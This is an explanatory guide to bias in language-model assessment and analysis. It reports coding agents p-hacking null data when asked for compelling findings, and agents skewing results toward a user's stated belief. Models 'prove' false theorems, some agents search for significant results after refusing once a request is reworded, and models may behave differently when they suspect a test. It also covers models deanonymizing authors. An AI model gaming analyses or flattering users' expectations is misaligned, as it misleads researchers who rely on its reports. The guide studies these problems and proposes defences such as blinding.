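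A second model can do the restating, but it needs to be told to remove the interpretation. When Yun and colleagues asked only for plain-language summaries, the spin remained. Three models rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when they read summaries of the abstracts that contained spin.

Asking the model to look for spin first is less work, but its effect is harder to interpret. In the screening example, it lowered GPT-4o Mini's scores from 7 to 4 with spin and from 3 to 2 without, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model scored more harshly in general. It also helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties. Giving the models their own earlier judgements of whether spin was present didn't help on that set, where spin added 1.99 points without those judgements and 2.00 with them.

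### Asking for criticism or for good news

A user can also present neutral numbers with a slanted request. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model four summaries of invented results, each with four different instructions, and collected 30 replies for every combination. Another model compared each reply with the correct interpretation. This table shows how often the reply's conclusion was wrong:

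| Results | Neutral | "Completely honest" | Look only for weaknesses | Look for any positive signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| An apparent effect explained by another factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No clear effect, sample too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The neutral request did best, or tied for best, on every kind of result. Asking for honesty gave no measurable benefit, and the difference between 3% and 13% is only three replies.

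Asking for brutal criticism, as people often do to avoid flattery, made the model here dismiss a real effect nearly every time, partly because the prompt told it to focus exclusively on flaws. Such a prompt can produce a useful list of objections, but not a useful verdict on whether the effect is real.

Most of the replies behind the 100% figure said that the study had shown there was no effect, when it was too small to show that. The model had been pushed towards good news but erred in the other direction, so someone checking only for exaggerated claims would miss the error.

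### When the model runs the analysis

Researchers increasingly use coding agents, which are models that write and run code, to analyse data. Any analysis involves choices, such as which people to include and which outcome to measure. Choosing the options that give the desired result is called *p-hacking*. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

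Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each analysed the same survey data 20 times under three prompts. The table shows how many runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis:

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
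|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Says that the analyst believes the hypothesis and favours tougher immigration laws | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The third prompt reversed most of Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates, so someone who checked only the regressions would have found little wrong. The share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

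Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the third prompt, only 8 did. But the counts show that a rule didn't offer much protection. Since 18 of the 20 runs with the third prompt found support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have found support. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 with a rule did. A rule is therefore much less useful if the agent already knows which answer the user wants when it writes the rule.

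The second prompt is the closer test of hiding the predicted direction, because it states a belief without asking for anything, and it made no clear difference. But Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief had a large effect. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, one of two opposing beliefs about each of four questions, including the one about immigration. All the agents received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report.

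On immigration, the agents that started with opposite beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, or 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The two groups got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they ran more analyses. For example, one agent from each group found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent reasoned that differences between countries might explain it and adjusted for them. Each group then tended to report an analysis that suited its belief.

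The two experiments used different models and measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs and looked only at the analysis each agent chose after a long search. An agent that has to try a hundred analyses has more chances to find one that fits its belief. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with no belief and averaged every estimate an agent produced, which would dilute any bias in choosing the final one.

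Reading the final report is not a good safeguard against bias. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, a second model found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human reviewers who didn't know the agent's belief, or that an agent had done the work, passed 78% of a sample by majority vote. The analyses were mostly defensible, and the bias lay in which ones the agents had chosen.

Leaving out the expected direction is still sensible, since it has almost no downside. The instruction "Test whether immigration changes support for social policies, in either direction" contains all the information the agent needs for the task.

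### Pressure to find something

An agent can also p-hack without favouring either direction. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated datasets from trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result for 54% of the datasets, GPT-6.1 Sol for 88% and GPT-6 Luna for 98%.

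These rates would be 5% if the agents had tested a single outcome chosen in advance, but the data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If those 18 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of datasets (1 − 0.95<sup>18</sup>), so an agent could reach Opus 5.5's rate by reporting the most significant result. The higher rates suggest a wider search, for instance through subgroups. The request for a compelling finding invited this, and the figures don't show what the agents would have done with a neutral request.

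The agents' restraint was also unreliable. In another test, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.4 times as likely to choose an analysis to report when the result was significant. Refusals are not much more reliable. In an experiment by Asher and colleagues, summarised by Balani and Panda, two coding agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them misconduct, but searched for such results when the request was described as reporting uncertainty.

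The simplest protection is to withhold some data from the agent and run its chosen analysis on them once. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran agents' analyses on fresh datasets with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, about the rate expected by chance.

They also propose a correction that needs no new data. It reruns the agent on many random subsamples to see whether the agent picks the same analysis more often when the result looks good. This reduced GPT-6 Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but took 640 reruns per dataset. With 240 reruns, the correction detected a modest real effect in 50% of datasets, while a test chosen in advance detected it in 79%.

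Researchers can also p-hack by rewording a request until an agent returns the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis before the model that will run it is available, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model.

### Masked labels and blind analysis

Physicists have a related problem. According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, experimenters who get a surprising result look for a bug, usually find one, and keep fixing bugs until the result agrees with the accepted value. They then stop looking, although other errors may remain, which biases results towards that value.

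In a *blind analysis*, physicists settle their method before they see the answer. There are two common ways to do this:

- **A hidden signal box.** Physicists searching for a rare event hide the part of the data where it would appear. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes how they open the box only after fixing the selection criteria and estimating how many ordinary events to expect.
- **A hidden offset.** Software adds a secret fixed number to the measurement, and the team removes it at the end. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) recommends this for cosmology, where blind analysis was then still uncommon.

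The team must then accept the result without changing any step of the analysis. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) explains that the procedure is otherwise not fully blind.

Not every physicist thinks blinding is worthwhile. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that some famous jumps in measured values coincided with better techniques, so they aren't evidence of bias. It also argues that blinding makes systematic errors harder to track down and can hide unexpected events.

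For a coding agent, the equivalent of hiding the answer is to mask the groups:

1. Copy the dataset and rename the treated and control groups A and B, using a coin toss to decide which is which. Keep the key and the original file out of the agent's reach.
2. Change the codebook to match. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when a codebook disagreed with the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two.
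3. Have the agent choose the exclusions, outcome and statistical model, and write down what would count as evidence that A did better, that B did better, or that the data can't tell.
4. Save the code and the rule, restore the labels and apply both without changes. Report any later analysis separately as exploratory.

Masking hides which group did better, so it should help against the kind of bias that Miao and colleagues found. But it can't stop an agent from trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, because the p-value of an ordinary two-sided test is the same whichever group is called A.

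To prevent that as well, the user can shuffle the group labels among the participants before the agent sees the data. Any difference the agent finds between the groups is then noise, so it can't tailor its choices to the real result. The user then discards the shuffled result and runs the saved code on the real data. Physicists do something similar when they choose their selection criteria using simulated data. The drawback, as the sceptic pointed out, is that the agent can't notice a real problem, such as many more people dropping out of one group.

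None of these experiments on coding agents compared masked labels with unmasked ones, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The case for masking rests on the logic of the method and its use in physics.

### False theorems presented as true

Asking a model to "prove that" a conjecture holds tells it which answer to expect. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested what happens when the statement is false. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had GPT-5 mini alter them into plausible false statements, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check them. One problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version asked for a proof that the difference was 40, an incorrect value.

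Ten models tried to solve 504 such problems. GPT-5 did best, but still offered a proof of the false statement in 29% of cases. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Some of what Petrov and colleagues call sycophancy is probably due to the difficulty of the problems. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. A model that can't work out the right answer may be unable to notice that the given one is wrong. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the rates are probably lower now on competition problems. But researchers ask about harder problems, which may again be too difficult for the model.

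Telling the models to check the statement before proving it reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved the most, by 34.1 percentage points. Most of the gains came from replies in which the model corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. A researcher who doesn't compare the last line of the proof with the original conjecture could think the model had proved the original.

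"Prove or refute" should work better, because it doesn't imply that the statement is true. Petrov and colleagues didn't test that wording. Their construction suggests an even better one for conjectures that contain a specific answer. It undoes the alteration and asks "What is the difference between the areas?" without mentioning 40.

The researcher can also ask the model to prove the statement in one conversation and its negation in another. If the model produces both proofs, at least one is wrong. This is more informative than asking how confident the model is. Petrov and colleagues found that using stated confidence to select among 16 replies from each of two Qwen models helped little or not at all.

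A conjecture that the model itself proposed needs the same treatment. When researchers made a false theorem look like something the model had proposed earlier in the conversation, the rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6 points. The conjecture should therefore go into a new conversation.

### Research ideas

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model assesses the same research idea differently when only its stated origin or the proposer's apparent confidence changes. The effects of an author's prestige on reviews of finished papers may not apply to research ideas, because an idea has no results yet and the assessor has less evidence to judge.

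The closest evidence concerns who actually wrote the idea. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared model judges with two human experts on 50 research proposals from nine AI systems, and checked whether the judges favoured proposals from their own model family. Qwen3.6-27B showed a negligible preference, smaller than the Claude 4.8 judge's.

In *IdeaScientist*, the two experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.56 with each other, and the best three model judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The paper treats these figures as comparable, but an average of two people's scores is less noisy than one person's score. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, so the models did slightly worse than a third expert would.

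Because these judgements are so noisy, scoring one idea with and without the sentence "I'm certain this will work" can't show whether the sentence raised the score. To find out, a user would need to compare open and blinded prompts on dozens of ideas. To assess a single idea, it is easier to delete the sentence and describe only the hypothesis, the reasons for it and the proposed test.

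## Checking whether the model has guessed what was hidden

A model can still work out what was hidden after a cue is deleted from the prompt. An anonymous research proposal may have a recognisable subject and style, and a question meant to be neutral may contain a phrase that only one side of a debate uses. *Unblinding* happens when an assessor learns or guesses the hidden information.

In drug trials, side effects often break the blinding. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* describes a set of placebo-controlled trials of which only four tested their blinding, and side effects revealed the treatment in all four.

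### Guesses compared with chance

Trials usually test for unblinding by asking people to guess which treatment each patient received. A blinding index devised by the statistician Heejung Bang compares the guesses with chance, one treatment group at a time:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers

"Don't know" answers count only toward the total. The index is 1 if every guess is right, −1 if every guess is wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, as they would on average with coin tosses. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give 0.2 as a strict limit for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but warn against relying too much on either.

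For example, *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* compared psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, with niacin. On day 8, a supposedly blinded rater could often tell which drug a patient had taken, guessing correctly for 12 of the 17 patients on psilocybin and 15 of the 17 on niacin. If the other guesses were wrong, the index is (12 − 5) ÷ 17 = 0.41 for the psilocybin group and (15 − 2) ÷ 17 = 0.76 for the niacin group.

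Blinding worked much better in a trial where cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had first interpreted a heart scan. The index was 0.07 for the AI's work and 0.09 for the sonographers'.

Bang's index can mislead when both groups lean towards the same answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an acupuncture trial in which patients' guesses hardly depended on what they had received. Of the 44 patients who had real acupuncture, 33 guessed that it was real, as did 36 of the 45 who had a sham version. Yet the index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, which looks like a failure of blinding.

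Petroff and colleagues propose comparing the two groups' guesses directly. In the acupuncture trial, 75% of one group and 80% of the other guessed "real", a small difference of −5 percentage points. They also advise against offering "don't know" as an answer, because how many patients choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In their own trial, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. They recommend asking early, because patients who recover may conclude that their treatment was real.

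Most trials skip the test. Only 16 of 154 placebo-controlled antidepressant trials ran it, and *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* cites a review that found fewer than a third of 112 psychedelic trials did. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials suggested it in 2001 but dropped it in 2010, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and doubts about what the guesses measure.

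### Asking the model to guess

The test is cheaper with a language model, because the user can put the question to a fresh copy of the assessor:

1. Start a new conversation with the same model and settings, with memory and web search off.
2. Paste in the blinded prompt, but replace the request for a verdict with a question about the hidden fact, such as "Who wrote this?" or "Does the person asking agree with this argument?"
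3. If there are only a few possible answers, list them and ask the model to choose one even if it is unsure.
4. Ask the same question about comparison texts that have a different right answer.

The model should guess who wrote the paper in a separate conversation from the one in which it rates the paper. Asking for the guess before the rating would draw the model's attention to the author. If the guess comes afterwards, the rating may influence it. A model that has just given a paper a high score may infer that someone eminent wrote it, just as a patient who has recovered in a drug trial may infer that they received the drug and not the placebo.

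When there are more than two possible answers, the user can measure how far the guesses are above chance:

index = (share correct − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

With two equally likely answers and no "don't know" option, this gives the same result as Bang's formula. But a small test can detect only strong unblinding. With 20 texts and two possible answers, the model has to get 15 right before luck is an unlikely explanation.

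If the user has only one text, asking the model to name the author is more informative than asking it to choose from a list. The model is very unlikely to name the right person by chance, so one correct name is good evidence of recognition. The comparison texts still matter, because a model that names the same famous economist for every paper on inflation will sometimes be right.

A wrong guess can also affect a verdict. If the model mistakes a student's essay for a professor's, it may score the essay too high. A belief that applies equally to every text is harmless in a comparison between two treatment groups, but it can still distort the score of a single draft. If a model assumes that users wrote whatever they paste in, as Goedecke suspects, it may inflate the scores of all their drafts. Asking the model "Did the person sending this text write it?" about several texts, some by the user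 and some not, would show whether it makes that assumption.

### Authors without names

Howell and colleagues ran a check like this before their experiment on university prestige. After they removed the names from ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who had written six of them. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended before the journal published the papers, but that data included the titles and authors from earlier versions and press coverage. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts, asked again, and confirmed that the model could no longer name anyone.

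A model can also pick out the author of a paper that wasn't in its training data. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave two models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each paper came with five names, including its last author's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Who guessed | The other four candidates | Correct | Index |
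|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers from any field | 68.5% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Experts on similar topics | 42.3% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | Experts on similar topics | 40.4% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 70B | Experts on the most similar topics | 37.0% | 0.21 |
| 20 graduate researchers | Experts on similar topics | 11% | −0.11 |

The models did worse as the candidates' topics became more alike, which means much of their success came from knowing who works on what. Rewording an abstract would not hide its topic.

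Gloire and Mitra emphasise that the models did nearly four times as well as people, but the human score is suspiciously low. The researchers got 11 of 100 guesses right. Random guessing would get about 20 right, and would do as badly as the researchers only about 1% of the time. The researchers also ranked the right author last in 39% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Something in the set-up or the scoring probably counted against them, so it is safer to compare the models with chance. The models scored roughly twice as well as random guessing would.

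Being obscure gave authors little extra protection from being identified. When the model narrowed the five names to about two, those two included the right person 54% of the time if that person was the paper's most published author and 52% if they were the least published. Two random picks would include the right person 40% of the time, so neither result is far above chance.

An ordinary assessor gets no list of candidates, but the newest models can do without one. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the models had no web access or samples of anyone's writing. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, a Chinese news report on the experiment, lists how often each model named the right reviewer:

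| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

Even with a full list of the 3,342 reviewers, random guesses would almost never be right. Fable 5.2 did equally well on 398 private reviews from other conferences, getting 56% correct. It also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

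These people had all written a lot, and many of the reviewers had presumably published papers under their own names. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing was in the training data. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages but couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

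The amount of text a model needs to identify an author also varies with the kind of writing. In a test quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Opus 4.7 needed only 124 words of a eulogy to identify her, but 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel.

A user can roughly gauge the risk that the model will recognize an author by asking it, in a separate conversation, how familiar it is with that person's writing. Desai and colleagues found that the answer predicts whether the model can identify the person's work. The model therefore probably can't name the intern who wrote a report, but it may recognize a well-known blogger's draft.

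Web access adds to the risk. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built an agent that used the internet to identify the people behind pseudonymous Hacker News accounts. An assessor with a search tool could find a draft's author just by searching for one of the draft's sentences.

In all these experiments, researchers asked the model who wrote the text. A model that only has to score the text may never infer who wrote it. A correct guess shows that the model can identify the author, but not that the author's identity affected the score.

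### Recognising its own writing

A model may also recognise text written by itself or a closely related model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so deleting the label "written by ChatGPT" does little to hide the source from it. The label itself also affects verdicts, but a model can favour its own text even without one.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether disguising the text would reduce a model's preference for its own answers. Five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, so that choosing its own was clearly a mistake.

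First they had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges then became better at choosing the right answer. Four more models showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer | After replacing two words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

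Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges became less able to recognise their own work. Mistral Small doesn't fit this explanation well, because it improved the most but identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the change and 7% afterwards.

The change could also cause new mistakes by making a judge's own answer less attractive when that answer was right. Overall, accuracy rose for six of the nine models but fell by 2.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.

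Next, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this to remove the remaining bias, but the bias increased. Once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with, which was their own wrong one. Paraphrasing can't prevent this without changing what the answers say.

This raises the question of whether a judge that picks its own wrong answer is favouring itself at all. It may simply be making the same mistake twice. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose that instead:

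self-preference = rate of choosing its own wrong answer − rate of choosing another model's wrong answer

Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this subtraction. On Mahbub and Feng's task, Llama 4 Scout had seemed to favour its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but the subtraction reduced this to 6.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B chose other models' wrong answers more often than its own. Some larger models still showed a clear bias, including Llama 3.3 70B, whose remaining self-preference was 23.3 points on a general knowledge test.

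Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that models can also be biased against their own answers. They paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about equally, and asked 20 models to choose between their own answer and another model's. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others', and three showed no clear preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both presentation orders only 19% of the time. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose any given model's answer in both orders 42% of the time.

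These figures include ordinary differences in taste. A model that writes long answers and prefers long answers will seem to favour itself, even if it can't tell who wrote them. Also, only two models rated the pairs as equal, and their scores agreed only moderately well (a correlation of 0.66), so the other answers may have been better than Claude Sonnet 4.5's own.

A model that misread a contract when drafting a summary may misread it again when checking the summary, and disguising the summary's style won't prevent that. A model from another company is a better assessor because it is less likely to share the first model's style or repeat its mistake. It can still have biases of its own, so its preferences need testing too.

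### Opinions that show in the wording

A text can reveal what its author believes as well as who the author is. In *Ask an LLM*, Carrigan gave Claude Opus 4.5 a page of an unpublished draft and asked where it came from. The model suggested a sociologist working in or near critical realism, a school of social theory, because the page cited Margaret Archer and used her terms. This is a single example, but such clues are common. Someone who asks about a "death tax" instead of an "estate tax", for instance, probably opposes the tax.

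A chatbot can also identify a user from their custom instructions alone. In *claude knows who you are*, a self-described minor blogger reports that Claude did this even after they had removed their location and some of the most revealing preferences.

When the text being assessed argues for something, the user needs to hide only their own view. To test whether requests reveal that view, a user could collect 20 requests to assess an argument for a four-day week, ten from colleagues who support the idea and ten from colleagues who oppose it. The user would then ask the model to guess each colleague's view from the request.

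Suppose the model guesses "supports" for eight of ten supporters and seven of ten opponents. The wording reveals little, since the rates differ by only 10 percentage points. But the model has guessed that 15 of the 20 people support the idea, and its assessments for all 15 may lean towards approval. Adding a sentence such as "I have been asked to check this argument and have no view on it" would help only if it were true. Otherwise, the user can ask for the best objection and the best defence before the score, which gives neither answer an obvious advantage.

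### When the model recognises a test

A model may also infer that someone is testing it for bias. Researchers call a model's knowledge of its own circumstances *situational awareness*, and Roytburg and colleagues note that some have treated self-preference as a sign of it. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the test will understate the cue's effect in ordinary use.

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether this changes a model's verdicts on drafts or arguments. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment is consistent with such an effect, because the bias appeared only after they added realistic details to the prompts. But those details could have produced the bias even if the model never suspected anything.

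Tests often contain obvious clues that they are tests. A prompt may mention fairness for no reason, describe an applicant in only two lines, or include a field that says whether the author is hidden. The user can avoid most of these clues by starting with real drafts and their usual prompt, and changing only the cue being tested.

The guessing test can also check whether the model recognizes test prompts. The user pastes test prompts and real requests into separate conversations and asks whether each is a test. If the model labels 80% of the test prompts and 30% of the real requests as tests, it can tell them apart, and the measured cue effect may not apply to real use. If it labels 80% of both as tests, the test prompts look no more like tests than the real requests do.

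### Disguising the text

If the model can identify the author, the user can change the text or the assessor. Each option can lose something that matters to the verdict:

| Remedy | What it can hide | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Change the title and abstract | A match with a version already online | The author's own account of the main point |
| Replace a few words | Some signs of a model's style | Little, if the synonyms are exact |
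| Paraphrase the whole text | Wording and style | Tone, careful qualifications, defined terms and some errors |
| Summarise it | Wording, style and telling details | Evidence and steps in the argument |
| Use a different assessor | Nothing in the text, but the new model may not recognise it | Accuracy, if the new model is weaker |

The right choice depends on what the model is asked to judge. A paraphrase is suitable for judging whether an argument is sound, but useless for judging how well it is written. A summary may be enough to decide whether a proposal is relevant to a funding programme, but it may leave out the step where the argument fails. It can also keep the slant of the original, as the summaries of medical abstracts did.

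The user should have the text paraphrased by a model that neither wrote it nor will assess it, with instructions to keep every claim, number, qualification and mistake. When the user is comparing two texts, the same model should paraphrase both, so that neither has a more familiar style. Mahbub and Feng didn't test rewording both answers, so the benefit is uncertain.

The most serious risk is that the paraphraser improves the argument. To check for this, the user can add a deliberate error to a copy of the text, such as a percentage that doesn't match its table, and see whether the paraphraser corrects it. The user should also repeat the guessing test on the paraphrase, as Howell and colleagues did. Paraphrasing may not hide the author, because the ideas may still identify them, and Desai and colleagues describe the available defences as limited.

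If several essays by one person are all labelled "Author A", a model that recognises one can identify the author of the others. Giving each essay its own label and its own conversation avoids this. SPIRIT's *Blinding (masking)*, guidance for people who write trial protocols, similarly warns against giving every patient in a treatment group the same code, because unblinding one patient then unblinds them all.

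Paraphrasing can also help measure whether recognition affects the score. The model scores several texts by the recognised author and several by people it can't identify, each in its original and paraphrased form. Suppose paraphrasing lowers the recognised author's average from 8.0 to 6.5 and the unknown authors' average from 7.0 to 6.5. Paraphrasing alone seems to lower scores by about 0.5 points, so recognition could explain the remaining 1.0 point or so of the recognised author's drop. This assumes that paraphrasing damages both sets of texts equally, which is less likely if the recognised author is an unusually good stylist.

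When no disguise works, a model that knows less about the author may be the better assessor. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right reviewer for only about 5% of the ICML reviews, compared with more than half for Fable 5.2. But a model that can't recognise an author may also be worse at spotting a bad argument, so the user should first test the less knowledgeable model on drafts of known quality. A user who keeps the model that recognised the author should report its guess next to the verdict and shouldn't describe the assessment as blinded.

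## Choosing what to hide and when to reveal it, with a worked assessment

Blinding can remove evidence along with bias. A lab's record is evidence about whether to believe its measurements, and the circumstances of someone asking for advice may make good general advice wrong for them. Before deleting a fact, the user has to decide whether it is evidence or only a cue that could bias the assessment.

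### A test for relevance

The test is whether the fact still changes the probability of the claim once the assessor knows the content of the text. If it doesn't, then

P(claim | text and fact) = P(claim | text)

where the vertical bar means "given". The user can then delete the fact without losing anything. If it does, the size of the change depends on how much more often the fact occurs when the claim is true than when it is false, among texts like this one:

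new odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if the claim is true ÷ probability of the fact if the claim is false)

Suppose a draft about the four-day week contains two claims, and journals have retracted two of its author's earlier papers because of made-up data. The numbers in this example are invented.

The first claim is that output rose by 6% in a pilot whose data only the author has seen. From the text alone, an assessor gives a probability of 0.80 that this figure is accurate, or odds of 4 to 1. The author's record matters here because an invented table can look exactly like an honest one. If retractions like this author's are five times as common among authors who report false figures as among those who report accurate ones, learning of them lowers the odds to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 0.44.

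The second claim is that weekly output stays the same if the working week falls from 40 hours to 32 and output per hour rises by 25%. Anyone can check that 32 × 1.25 = 40. After that check, neither the retractions nor a prestigious award would affect the assessment of this claim.

The result of the test depends on the question being asked as well as the fact being considered. An assessor can usually tell from the text whether the reasons support the conclusion, but may not be able to tell whether the conclusion is true, because the draft may leave out contrary evidence that an expert author is more likely than a novice to know about. The test also assumes that the assessor can follow the argument. If a proof is too hard for the model to check, the mathematician's reputation is still evidence of whether it is correct.

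The same goes for facts about the user. A four-day week may not suit a team that has to answer the phone five days a week, so the prompt needs to include that requirement. It doesn't need to include the fact that the user has already promised the change to the staff, unless the question is what to do about the promise.

When an author's record does matter, the text often lacks more useful evidence. If an independent analyst confirms the 6% figure from the raw data, the old retractions matter much less.

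Even a fact that passes the test may not belong in the prompt. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a DNA examiner who learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. If this influences the examiner's result, the court counts the eyewitness twice, once through the testimony and once through the DNA evidence. A manager can make the same mistake if the author's name has already raised the model's score and the manager then gives the work extra credit because they trust the author.

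Dror recommends withholding irrelevant facts and generally keeping relevant ones, with a possible exception for those that are only slightly relevant but very biasing. Applied to prompts, that gives four cases:

| The fact | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Has no bearing on the question | The author's job title, when the question is whether the sums are right | Leave it out |
| Is relevant and unlikely to bias the model | The number of teams in the pilot | Include it from the start |
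| Is relevant but could bias the model | The author's record of errors | Reveal it after a blinded verdict |
| Is slightly relevant and could bias the model a lot | The author campaigns for shorter hours | Leave it out and weigh it separately |

### When fairness depends on knowing

Hiding a person's background can also produce unfair decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of two groups of students. In one group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group the pattern is reversed. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent among finance students will pick the wrong people from the first group. The employer may still hire equal shares of both groups, so comparing the totals would not reveal the mistake.

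Their alternative is to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. In symbols, where x and y are two people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each possible outcome for person x, D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for this task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on d, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 10 percentage points. An engineering degree in one group and a finance degree in the other might be equally good signs of talent, but an assessor can't tell that without knowing each applicant's group.

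Dwork and colleagues call choosing d one of the most challenging aspects of their approach, and they want the measure to be public and open to debate. Before revealing a person's background to a model, a user can do the equivalent by writing down how that background should count.

Most fairness tests for language models would not detect when blinding hides a group difference that ought to count. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) examined 37 earlier benchmarks and found that 32 assume models should never treat groups differently, so a blinded model would do well on them.

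Revealing the background doesn't guarantee that the model will use it properly either. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tested ways to help models recognize when group membership should count, using ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The method it proposes did best in only 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

### Staged disclosure

When a fact is relevant but could bias the model, the user can try *staged disclosure*, in which they record a blinded verdict first, then reveal the fact and record any change.

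The method comes from forensic science. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear one may start to see the suspect's features in the smudge. In the Madrid bombing case, this contributed to a false match by the FBI. The first examiner marked seven points on the print from the scene, then reinterpreted five of them to fit the wrong man's print.

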